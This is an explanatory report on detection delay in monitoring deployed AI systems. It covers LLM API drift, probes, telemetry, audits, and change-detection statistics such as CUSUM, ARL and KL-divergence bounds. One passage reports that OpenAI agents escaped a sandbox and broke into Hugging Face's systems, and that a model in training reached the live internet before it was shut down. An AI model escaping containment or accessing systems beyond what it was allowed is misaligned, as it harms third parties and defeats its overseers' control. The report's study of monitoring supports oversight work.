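# How fast different monitoring methods detect behavioural change in deployed AI systems

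## What counts as a behavioural change, and who is watching for it

After releasing an AI system, companies update its model, edit its instructions, move it to other machines and sometimes break it by accident. Any of these can change how the system answers, and the people who rely on it often aren't told. Monitoring is meant to detect such changes, but methods differ widely in detection delay, the time between when a change begins to affect outputs and when somebody raises an alarm. Comparing methods requires some agreement on what counts as a change.

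### More than the weights

Most of the systems this report covers run on a large language model (LLM), a network whose numerical weights turn a text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Users reach the model through the provider's system, which puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually can't see, before their text. The provider also sets a temperature, which governs how often the system picks less likely tokens, and may quantize the weights (store them at lower precision) to reduce running costs. A router sends each request to one of many servers, where a graphics processor (GPU) handles it in a batch with other people's requests. Many products also look up documents or call outside tools before they answer.

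A change in any of these layers can change the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning (further training on new examples), quantization and edited system prompts as causes, along with more mundane ones: updated GPU software, a different GPU, or a routing error that sends requests to misconfigured servers. Other requests processed in the same batch also have a small effect. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the token probabilities fluctuated around a steady average.

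A fixed model name guarantees very little about behaviour. In summer 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sampled answers from 31 commercial endpoints (addresses through which a provider serves one model to outside users) for four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of those models, which gave the study a reference for comparison. At 11 of the 31 endpoints, the answers followed a different distribution from the reference. Because the study compared copies of a model rather than the same endpoint at different times, the 11 differences can't be counted as changes over time.

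### Behaviour as a distribution

An LLM may well give two different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed, so one strange answer is weak evidence of a behavioural change. The statistical literature uses "behaviour" to mean the distribution of outputs for a given mix of inputs, or how often the system gives each kind of answer. A behavioural change is a lasting difference in that distribution for the same kind of input.

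Nobody can tabulate a distribution over all possible paragraphs, so many methods work with scores instead. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) defines this approach formally. A scoring function *B*(*x*, *y*) takes a prompt *x* and the model's answer *y* and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as how toxic the answer is. The behaviour of model *M*, as far as *B* measures it, is the distribution of scores its answers receive on many prompts drawn from a fixed mix. This distribution is then compared with the one obtained in the same way from the current version, *M′*.

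This leaves two choices unstated: the score and the mix of prompts. A toxicity score won't show that the model has become worse at arithmetic. If the score comes from a judge (a model that grades another model's outputs), the judge may be what changed, and *Who Drifted* (2026) tries to distinguish the two cases. The mix of prompts matters because some changes affect very few of them. Richter and colleagues concede that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 500 prompts has about a 5% chance of including at least one.

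### Abrupt, gradual, intermittent, partial

The simplest change is abrupt. For example, a provider swaps the model at noon, and every answer after that comes from the new distribution. Most detection theory starts from this case because the onset, when the change begins to affect outputs, is a single point in time.

Gradual change has no clear onset. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, think slow drift is often a more realistic picture of deployment than one sharp shift followed by stability. If the error rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point a week, the change begins in the first week in principle, but no method could have raised a justified alarm then.

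A behavioural change can be intermittent. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention that a provider might switch to a lighter model when traffic peaks. Someone who tests the service only at four every morning would miss the switch.

Partial changes affect only some requests, so they are hard to see in an average. Chauvin and colleagues note that the infrastructure bugs that degraded Anthropic's Claude in 2025 affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak. If a fault cut the share of correct answers from 90% to 60% on that proportion of requests, the overall share would fall only to 85.2%. The affected users would get much worse answers, but the operator's dashboard would show a drop of less than five points. A provider could also serve different variants for different kinds of query, and then a fixed test question might reach an unchanged variant every time.

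### Changed system or changed users

The words "for the same kind of input" matter because a change in the mix of inputs can change overall rates even when the system stays the same. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1% of everyday questions and 20% of medical ones. If medical questions grow from 5% to 15% of the traffic, the overall refusal rate roughly doubles, from 1.95% to 3.85%.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and output stays the same. In practice, both often change together. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of medical diagnosis, where an epidemic changes how common a disease is and a mutation changes its symptoms. LLM systems have even more places where drift can start, and Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists the prompts, model, retrieval system, tools, user feedback and refusal policy. Users also adapt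 to the answers they get, so a change in the system can later change its inputs.

One way to distinguish a change in the model from a change in what users ask is to send the model the same questions every time. Another is to group live traffic by type of question and monitor each type separately, though this depends on sorting the questions accurately. Someone monitoring for harm may not want to make this distinction. If a new group of users gets bad medical advice from an unchanged model, that still warrants an alarm, though it isn't a behavioural change in the sense used here.

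### Any difference, or one that matters

Two research groups can both say that they detect changes in a model and be after quite different things.

Log probability tracking tests for any difference between *P* and *Q*, the distributions of responses before and after. Two versions count as equal only if they match on every prompt. In experiments on open models, the method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that any systematic difference can undermine the reproducibility of research, so providers ought to disclose it. The strict test is right for a scientist who reruns last month's experiment, but it is close to useless as an alarm for a company that ships an update every week, because the company already knows that it changed something and wants to know whether the change did damage.

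Podkopaev and Ramdas built their method to answer that second question. They pick a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and call its average the risk. Let *R*₀ be the risk on trusted data from before deployment and *R* the risk in use. The alarm should sound only when there is good evidence that *R* > *R*₀ + ε, where ε is a tolerance set in advance. They give a 10% fall in accuracy as an example. Smaller increases in risk count as benign, as do any improvements.

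Richter and colleagues apply the tolerance to language models, but they use it on the distance between two distributions of scores, so the direction of a change no longer matters. Their test flagged a model that translated much better than the baseline. The tolerance, ε, is hard to choose because nobody has intuitions about this distance, which is the largest gap in average output that a small neural network of a given type can produce between the two sets of scores. They therefore calibrated ε against differences they were willing to accept. On toxicity, Llama 3 with altered sampling settings was 0.0038 from the unaltered model, and they used that distance as the tolerance for a strict audit. A version tuned to refuse less was at 0.076, twenty times as far. For translation, they used the distance between plain prompts and prompts with worked examples, about 0.0072. This procedure is sensible,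 but the result depends on which harmless change is chosen as the yardstick, and knowing the right tolerance for toxicity doesn't help in choosing one for translation.

There is no agreed definition of a behavioural change outside the laboratory either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent checks on the leading AI companies, points out that AI auditors have no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for what is material.

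The choice of target can also delay detection. For data that drift over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the tolerance with the running risk, the average since monitoring began. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, with a method they also try on an LLM. Suppose a system makes 5% errors for 900 days and then jumps to 15%, with a tolerance of five points. The earlier record holds the running average down, so it takes another 900 days to reach 10%, even if every error is known immediately. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising the alarm as soon as any test rejects.

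### Who is watching

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to find out how organisations monitor deployed AI systems in practice. In April and May 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside specialists and one with 157 people. It also reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A behavioural change can span more than one category. For example, a routing error is an operational fault, but its symptoms appear under functionality, which a different team may well be monitoring.

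NIST's *New Report* announcement describes AI monitoring as "a vast and fragmented space". Participants had no trusted guidelines for choosing methods, no settled baselines and no common rules for reporting incidents. Some asked who should be doing the monitoring, and one asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" These findings come from near-verbatim notes from invited practitioners and excerpts from papers. They are good evidence of what people in the field find missing, but they don't compare how fast different methods work. Sorting the evidence by its five main sources helps with that comparison.

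Telemetry is the data that the operator records from real use, such as logs, error rates, automatic scores and thumbs-down clicks. It can run continuously and cover all the traffic, which no other source does. But outsiders rarely get to see it, and a log entry doesn't show whether the answer was correct. Checking that requires correct labels, which arrive late, cost money or never exist. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants also described organisations underusing the telemetry they collect and having logs scattered across distributed infrastructure.

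User reports are complaints and bug reports that users send to support or post in public. They arrive when someone is annoyed enough to write. Users try things that no tester would think of, and they notice failures that matter to them. But they seldom have a baseline, and one user can't easily tell whether the system has changed or has just given them several bad outputs by chance. Asking users directly doesn't help much. Participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones to respond.

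A probe is a fixed test input that someone sends to the system repeatedly. The operator can do this, as can any customer or researcher with access to an endpoint. Because the input stays the same, a change in what users ask can't cause a false alarm. How often someone can run a probe depends on its cost. One volunteer project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues kept costs down by requesting a single token each time, and checked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months. Probes can't show why a system changed. When Chauvin's team asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

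Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make the system misbehave. Company staff, hired specialists, outside researchers or other AI models can carry it out, typically before a release and sometimes after a major update. It suits the search for rare failures that would take a long time to appear in ordinary traffic. Richter and colleagues consider such exercises too expensive for continuous monitoring. Red-teamers also invent new attacks as they go, so a failure they find today may have been there all along, and the only way to tell is to rerun the same attack on the old version.

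External audits are examinations by people outside the company, ideally with access to internal documents, staff and non-public versions of the model. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors work for a few weeks and take much of what the company tells them on trust. The second level takes months. The top two would include continuous monitoring, and neither was feasible as of January 2026. An audit can uncover things that no probe would, such as a safety procedure that exists only on paper, but its findings about a system's behaviour may become misleading within days or weeks. The proposed remedy is to set a different schedule for each kind of check: a detailed review of governance once or twice a year, a review after each release or serious incident, and continuous automated checks of the system's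 behaviour.

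## What it means to detect a change fast

Published detection times are hard to compare. A company that reports catching a fault in 15 minutes may have counted from when the fault began or from when the first complaint came in. Anyone can also make a monitoring method faster by letting it raise more false alarms.

### From onset to repair

Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot, and an edit to the system prompt removes the rule on refunds for group bookings. The times below are invented.

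| Stage | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The edited prompt goes live | Monday 09:00 |
| First affected output | A customer asks about a group refund and gets a wrong answer | Monday 09:20 |
| First recorded signal | A customer clicks thumbs-down, and the log stores the click | Monday 11:00 |
| Alarm | The daily count of thumbs-down clicks crosses its threshold | Tuesday 09:00 |
| Confirmation | An engineer reads the conversations and agrees that something is wrong | Tuesday 10:30 |
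| Diagnosis | The engineer traces the wrong answers to the edit | Tuesday 15:00 |
| Fix | The company restores the old prompt | Tuesday 16:00 |

The detection delay, from onset to alarm, is 24 hours. Counting from the first recorded signal to the alarm gives 22 hours, and counting from onset to confirmation gives 25.5. The company could honestly call any of these its "time to detect". The 22-hour figure is the easiest to produce because both times are in the log, whereas somebody has to work out the onset afterwards. The stages can also happen in a different order. For example, an engineer who undoes every recent edit as soon as the alarm sounds will fix the fault before diagnosing it.

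Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two 30-minute targets that OpenAI has published for its internal research systems, and they are easy to mix up. They concern single unauthorised actions by models in training and testing rather than behavioural change in a deployed product, but the same stages apply. The first target covers the time from signal to alarm. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. The second covers the time from alarm to confirmation, and applies to likely violations of critical security boundaries. Staff have 30 minutes after the alert to establish that it is false, or else they are expected to pause the activity.

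A third 30-minute figure is a detection delay. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox (a closed test environment) and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the point of escape. This is weaker evidence than a live detection because OpenAI already knew what had happened. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring of frontier models across most internal and external deployment settings.

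OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of "a decision to intervene". NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes a more exact definition, in which the clock starts when the system receives the instruction to stop. The figure is therefore a response time. By then a person or an automatic monitor has already noticed the problem, which could have taken a minute or a month. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software that runs the model checks whether each job still has permission to continue, and it caches recent answers to cope with the volume of requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the system covers research jobs, while OpenAI's public services have separate means of taking a model down.

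In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a model in training reached the live internet. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run continued until somebody shut it down by hand around 2.5 hours later, according to NDTV, after confusion over whether it should have been stopped. Faster detection could have ended the run at most 15 minutes sooner.

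### Average run length and expected detection delay

Statisticians measure detection delay from the onset of the change to the alarm, usually in observations. Let *X*₁, *X*₂, … be the observations, such as the scores of successive answers, and let *X*ₖ be the first observation from the changed system. The monitor raises its alarm at observation *T*.

*T* must be a stopping time, which means that the decision to raise the alarm at observation *n* can depend only on *X*₁ to *X*ₙ. If an analyst reviews a month of logs and finds that the trouble was visible on the 3rd, the 3rd isn't an alarm time, because the analyst needed the rest of the month's data to identify it.

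The two basic measures are

ARL = *E*₀[*T*]

EDD(*k*) = *E*ₖ[*T* − *k* + 1 | *T* ≥ *k*]

where *E*₀ is the average when nothing ever changes and *E*ₖ is the average when the change begins at observation *k*. The average run length (ARL) is therefore the average number of observations up to a false alarm. The expected detection delay (EDD) leaves out the cases in which a false alarm sounded before onset. The + 1 counts the observation that sets off the alarm, though some authors omit it.

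A detector with an ARL of 1,000 can raise a false alarm well before its 1,000th observation. For many detectors, the chance of a false alarm is about the same at every step, so an ARL of 1,000 means a roughly 10% chance of a false alarm within the first 100 observations.

The EDD depends on *k*, which nobody knows in advance. Moshe Pollak's criterion, from 1985, takes the largest EDD(*k*) over all possible onsets. Gary Lorden's, from 1971, is harsher. It also takes the worst history of observations before the change:

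Pollak: the largest value, over *k*, of *E*ₖ[*T* − *k* + 1 | *T* ≥ *k*]

Lorden: the largest value, over *k* and over every history *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ₋₁ without an alarm, of *E*ₖ[*T* − *k* + 1 | *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ₋₁]

The difference between Pollak's and Lorden's criteria matters for monitors that are slower to raise an alarm after a good period. For example, a monitor might keep a smoothed error rate, calculated each day as 90% of the previous day's value plus 10% of that day's error rate, and raise the alarm when it exceeds 20%. Suppose the system's error rate is normally about 10% but is exactly 30% every day after a change. The monitor takes 7 days to raise the alarm if the smoothed rate starts at 10%, and 11 if a long run of nearly perfect days has brought it down to almost zero. Pollak's criterion averages over the histories that normally occur and gives about 7 days, while Lorden's uses the worst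 history and gives 11.

Pollak's average is reasonable for accidents, since when a GPU fails doesn't depend on the monitor's current score. Lorden's criterion guards against somebody who can time the change, such as an attacker who waits for a quiet spell. The two criteria agree for CUSUM, a detector that keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and never lets it fall below zero. The total starts at zero, so no history can leave CUSUM further from an alarm than it was at the start.

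### Speed at a given false-alarm rate

A monitor that raises an alarm at every observation has the shortest possible delay but is useless. The problem is harder to spot in a monitor that raises fewer alarms but still too many.

Suppose a probe has a known right answer, and the system gets it wrong 5% of the time normally and 50% of the time after a change. A rule that raises the alarm at the first wrong answer detects the change after 2 probes on average, but its ARL is only 20. Waiting for two wrong answers in a row raises the delay to 6 probes and the ARL to 420. Waiting for three raises them to 14 and about 8,400. All three rules are the same method with different settings. A rival method with a delay of 5 probes and an ARL of about 8,400 should be compared with the third version, which has a similar ARL, and the rival is nearly three times as fast. Comparing it with the first version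 would make it look slower.

Detection delays are comparable only at equal false-alarm rates. Even the best possible detector takes longer to detect a change as the required average run length (ARL) before a false alarm goes up, because each observation carries limited information about the change.

The false-alarm rates also have to be in the same unit. An ARL of 10,000 observations means one false alarm about every 14 months for a probe sent every hour, but one every hour for a monitor that scores 10,000 conversations an hour. Since false alarms take up staff time, matching methods on false alarms per month usually makes more sense than matching them on false alarms per observation.

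### Observations, hours, money and people

Suppose two methods each raise one false alarm a year on a service that handles 5,000 conversations an hour. An hourly probe needs 12 observations to detect a certain change, at a cent each, so it takes 12 hours and costs 12 cents. An automatic judge that scores every conversation needs 5,000 observations, at a fifth of a cent each, so it takes one hour and costs $10. The probe needs fewer observations and costs less, but the judge detects the change sooner. On a service with 100 conversations an hour, the judge would take 50 hours, and the probe would be faster as well as cheaper.

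Ranking detection methods by the number of people affected can give another order. If the larger service releases an update to everyone and detects the fault in an hour, 5,000 conversations have gone through the faulty version. If it first releases the update to 1% of users and takes 20 hours to detect the fault, only 1,000 have. The fault does less harm in the second case, despite the slower detection, because the company limited the release. When a change affects only some requests, only those should count.

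No single unit of detection speed suits every purpose. A researcher paying for probes will care about cost, and a hospital should care about how many patients a faulty model has assessed.

### Changes that the monitor never finds

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tests a monitor for medical risk models and reports detection, delay and run length together, which makes the first trap visible. The monitor tracks the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and patients who are uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. For each window of 1,200 patients, it subtracts the normal gap and an allowance of 0.005 from the observed gap, then adds the result to a CUSUM total. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, which the researchers set at 4, 6 or 8 times σ, the standard deviation of the gap in normal operation, with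 a minimum of 0.15.

The study used only synthetic patients, with three separately generated populations for each of 16 diseases, making 48 runs of 40 windows each. At window 20, the researchers introduced a fault that made the model miss more of the sick patients in the disadvantaged group.

| Threshold | Faults detected | Mean delay if detected (windows) | Mean delay with misses counted as 20 (windows) | False alarms | ARL (windows) |
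|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 41 of 48 | 1.46 | 4.2 | 59 | 10 |
| 6σ | 40 of 48 | 2.50 | 5.4 | 27 | 21 |
| 8σ | 38 of 48 | 2.87 | 6.4 | 11 | 52 |

The first column of delays averages only the runs in which the monitor found the fault. Roy and colleagues warn that this understates how much a strict threshold delays detection, because the faults it misses drop out of the average. The delay in a missed run is censored, meaning it is known only to be longer than the time available, here about 20 windows. The second column counts each miss as exactly 20 windows, a lower limit. With misses included this way, the average delay rises by at least 2.3 windows, or about 2,700 patients, from the loosest to the strictest threshold, compared with 1.4 windows when misses are left out.

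In this study the strict threshold looks slower whether or not missed changes are counted, but leaving them out can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are ten changes, five large and five subtle. A loose detector finds the large ones in 2 hours and the subtle ones in 20, for an average of 11 hours. A strict one finds the large ones in 4 hours and misses the subtle ones. Its average is 4 hours, so it looks almost three times as fast, although it took twice as long to find the large changes.

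The formula for expected detection delay (EDD) assumes that the monitor runs until it raises an alarm, so every change has a delay. Experiments and incident records end at some point, and changes missed by then have no measured delay. Researchers can include these misses by reporting the share of all changes detected within a fixed time, such as a day. They can also report the median delay over all changes, ranking the misses as the longest delays. This median gives a finite delay as long as the monitor detects more than half of the changes.

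*KAISEN* calculates each ARL by dividing the 576 monitored windows before the fault by the number of false alarms. Each run contributed only 12 of those windows, so the ARL of 52 is an extrapolation. At 6σ, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of generated populations, where they occurred about once every 7 windows, so the overall ARL of 21 doesn't describe any of the sets. Seven of the eight missed faults came from another set, where a noisier baseline had raised the threshold.

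Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may not suit another, and they decline to recommend a default. They suggest choosing a target ARL first, then calibrating the threshold on data from the population where the model will run. The study shows that two monitors with the same nominal setting can have very different false-alarm rates, but it used synthetic data and only three sets of populations, so it can't establish how often this problem arises in hospitals.

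### A small error rate, repeated

The second trap is running many tests that each have a 5% false alarm rate, a common choice in research. Someone who runs one such test a day on an unchanged system will get a false alarm every 20 days on average, and has a 79% chance of at least one in 30 days. Many monitoring tools test each input variable, or feature, separately. With 14 independent features, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% each day.

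The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Dividing 5% by 14 gives about 0.36% per feature and brings the daily chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. That still means a false alarm every 20 days on average, because the correction covers only the tests run on a single day. Covering a 30-day month would mean dividing by 420 (14 features times 30 days), and a monitor with no planned end date would need a different kind of test that stays valid however often someone checks it.

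Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, looked for this problem by simulating 30 days of monitoring, with five repeats for each setting. Each day used a fresh random batch of records from Adult Income, a standard dataset with 14 features and about 30,000 records after cleaning. The underlying data didn't change, so every alarm was false.

The experiment compared five detectors. The population stability index (PSI) sorts a feature's values into ten bins, compares the share of values in each bin, and raises an alarm above 0.2. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the cumulative distributions of a feature. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all the features together. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to distinguish new records from old ones and raises an alarm if the classifier does this well enough. The table gives the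 average number of days, out of 30, with a false alarm.

| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

PSI raises false alarms with small batches, mainly because its threshold is fixed. With ten bins and a large reference set, random variation alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9 divided by the batch size. That average is 0.18 for a batch of 50 records, just under the threshold, and 0.045 for a batch of 200.

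The KS, LSDD and MMD tests used the 5% error rate, but they raised fewer false alarms than repeated testing should produce. At 5%, a single test should raise a false alarm on 1.5 days out of 30, and 14 independent tests on about 15. None of the three detectors averaged more than 0.6 days at any batch size. Singh says that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, yet the detailed results for all three are identical with and without it. The paper also gives the corrected level for 14 features as about 0.007, twice the right value. Repeated testing still increases the chance of a false alarm, but this experiment is poor evidence for how often that causes trouble in practice.

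Singh's study is more useful on the trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. In a separate set of trials, Singh gradually shifted the age feature by 5 to 20 years. KS raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift and adversarial validation on up to 46%. MMD detected almost nothing, though it would have looked like one of the best detectors if judged only on false alarms.

Frequent false alarms can also slow the later stages of a response. If a real change comes once in 100 days and false alarms come on 51% of days, only about one alarm in 50 is real. Singh warns that engineers start to ignore such alerts or switch them off. A monitor might then flag a real change within a day of its start, but engineers might not confirm it for weeks.

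## The least delay that the information allows

At a given false-alarm rate, there is a minimum detection delay that no algorithm can beat. This minimum depends on how differently the system behaves after the change and on how rare false alarms have to be. Statisticians worked out the theory between the 1950s and the 1980s, largely for industrial quality control, and it applies to any AI system whose outputs meet the theory's conditions.

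### Evidence per observation

Suppose a monitor checks each answer for a fault, and a change raises the share of faulty answers from 1% to 2%. A faulty answer is twice as likely after the change as before, so it is evidence for a change. A fault-free answer is slightly less likely (98% against 99%), so it is weak evidence against one. Statisticians measure this evidence by the log-likelihood ratio, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a result's probability after the change to its probability before. A faulty answer adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a fault-free answer subtracts 0.010.

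The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, written D(after||before), is the average evidence per observation once the change has happened. If the fault rate goes from *p* to *q*,

D(after||before) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

For a rise from 1% to 2%, this comes to 0.0039 nats per answer. With more than two possible outcomes *x*, the formula becomes

D(after||before) = the sum over *x* of after(*x*) ln(after(*x*)/before(*x*))

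with an integral in place of the sum for continuous measurements. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For small changes it grows with the square of the change, so halving the rise in the fault rate leaves about a quarter of the evidence.

The order of the two distributions matters. D(before||after), which is 0.0031 in this example, is the average evidence against a change while the system is still normal. A running total of the evidence for a change therefore drifts down before the change and up after it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes this reversal as the basis of the standard detectors.

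### Why a detector needs ln(ARL) nats

The classical bound ties the expected detection delay (EDD) to the average run length (ARL):

EDD ≥ about ln(ARL)/D(after||before)

Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove a general version of it in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*.

A detector with a long ARL rarely raises a false alarm, so there must be some stretch of *n* observations in which its chance of raising one, if it has stayed silent until then, is at most *n*/ARL. If the change begins at the start of that stretch, the next *n* observations carry about *n*D nats of evidence, so the observed sequence is typically about e^(*n*D) times as likely under the new behaviour as under the old. The detector's output depends only on the sequence, so the change can multiply its chance of an alarm by at most roughly that factor. The chance is then at most about e^(*n*D) × *n*/ARL,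 which stays close to zero until *n*D gets near ln(ARL).

The least delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so making false alarms ten times rarer requires only another 2.3 nats of evidence, or about 590 more answers in the example, whatever the starting ARL.

### How CUSUM reaches the bound

E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954. After each observation *X*ₙ it updates its running total, *S*, by the rule

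*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + ln(after(*X*ₙ)/before(*X*ₙ)))

and raises the alarm as soon as *S*ₙ reaches a threshold *h*. In the example, each fault raises *S* by 0.693, and about 68 fault-free answers in a row cancel it out. Faults normally come about once in 100 answers, so *S* keeps falling back to zero. After the change they come about once in 50, and *S* tends to climb.

The reset at zero is needed because nobody knows when the change will begin. Without it, a million normal answers would leave the total at about −3,100 nats, and evidence of a real change would first have to offset that deficit.

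To find the ARL, *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) divides the path of *S* into cycles. Each cycle starts with *S* at zero and ends when *S* either falls back to zero or reaches *h*. While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio of each observation averages exactly 1, so the average of e^*S* within a cycle also stays at 1. The chance that e^*S* reaches e^*h* in a cycle is therefore at most e^(−*h*). A false alarm takes at least e^*h* cycles on average, and each cycle lasts at least one observation, so the ARL is at least e^*h*. This means a threshold of ln(ARL) is always high enough. After a change, *S* gains D nats per observation on average and reaches this threshold in about ln(ARL)/D observations, which matches the lower bound on delay.

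Gary Lorden turned this into a theorem in 1971 (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). He proved that as the ARL grows without limit, the ratio between CUSUM's worst-case delay and the smallest possible one approaches 1. In 1986 George Moustakides proved the stronger result that, at every ARL, no detector has a shorter delay than CUSUM by Lorden's criterion (strictly, this holds for a very slightly modified version of CUSUM). Both results assume that the distributions before and after the change are known.

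These results describe average delays, and individual delays vary a lot. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with one simulated run, in which the mean of noisy data shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes 60 observations after the shift, compared with an average delay of roughly 240 at that threshold. With a threshold of 1, the same data trigger a false alarm at observation 112.

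### Common faults and rare ones

With an ARL of 1,000,000, ln(ARL) is 13.8. If the fault rate doubles from 1% to 2%, D is 0.0039 and the formula gives a delay of about 3,500 answers. If it doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, D is 0.0000039 and the delay is about 3.6 million answers.

The second figure can't be a true minimum, because an alarm that ignores the data and goes off at random, with a one-in-a-million chance at each answer, also has an ARL of 1,000,000, and its average delay is one million answers. The formula is a limit for very long ARLs. According to *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020), nearly all the earlier optimality results are of this kind. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that the formula no longer applies when the change is very small relative to the ARL.

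A closer approximation treats CUSUM's total as a continuous random path. It takes two steps. First find the *x* that satisfies

e^*x* − *x* − 1 = ARL × D(before||after)

and then calculate

EDD ≈ (*x* − 1 + e^(−*x*))/D(after||before)

The table gives both results for the two doublings and for two versions of a third example, a fault that affects only a small share of requests.

| Change in fault rate | D (nats) | ln(ARL)/D | Closer approximation |
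|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.0039 | 3,500 | 1,800 |
| 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 0.0000039 | 3.6 million | 240,000 |
| 1% to 1.072% (all requests) | 0.000026 | 540,000 | 94,000 |
| 1% to 10% (affected requests only) | 0.144 | 96 | 70 |

Since CUSUM is optimal, the last column also estimates the least possible delay. The simple formula overestimates this delay in every row, and the error is worst where ARL × D is small. This is mainly because a threshold of ln(ARL) is higher than necessary. In the first row, a threshold of about 7.8 is enough to produce an ARL of 1,000,000, because the total is so often at or near zero.

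In the second row, the system produces only about five faults between the onset and the average alarm. At the same setting, the monitor raises one false alarm for every ten faults that occur in normal operation. For harms that occur once in 100,000 answers, even the best possible monitor has very little evidence to work with.

### Dilution

Suppose a routing error affects 0.8% of requests and raises their fault rate from 1% to 10%. The fault rate across all requests rises only from 1% to 1.072%. For a monitor that watches this overall rate, the simple formula gives a delay of 540,000 requests. The closer approximation gives 94,000, which is about 19 hours on a service with 5,000 requests an hour.

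By the simple formula, a monitor that watches only the affected slice needs 96 observations. Since one request in 125 belongs to the slice, it must wait for 12,000 requests, 1/45 of the number needed to monitor the pooled rate. The closer approximation gives 70 observations, or about 8,800 requests, which arrive in under two hours.

The two monitors don't have the same false-alarm rate per request, though, because an ARL of a million observations in the slice corresponds to 125 million requests. If the slice monitor also raised one false alarm per million requests, it would need fewer than 40 observations, or under 5,000 requests, to detect the change.

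That assumes the operator knows which slice to watch. An operator who doesn't can divide the traffic into 125 equal slices and run a separate CUSUM on each. For one false alarm per million requests overall, each CUSUM needs an ARL of a million of its own observations, which brings the delay back to 70 observations, or 8,800 requests. Not knowing the slice therefore raises the evidence needed for an alarm by ln(125), or 4.8 nats, which takes about 33 more observations. This added delay is modest compared with the delay from pooling all the traffic.

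Dividing traffic helps only if one of the slices matches the fault. An operator who divides it by language won't gain anything if the fault depends on which server handles the request, because 0.8% of the requests in every language are then bad. The fault would be just as diluted in each of the 125 slices as in the undivided traffic, and each slice would contain less data.

### Scoring can't add information

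Pooling loses evidence because it throws away the record of which slice each request belonged to. The data-processing inequality is the general rule. If a monitor computes a score *B* from the output *X*, then

D(after||before) for *B* ≤ D(after||before) for *X*

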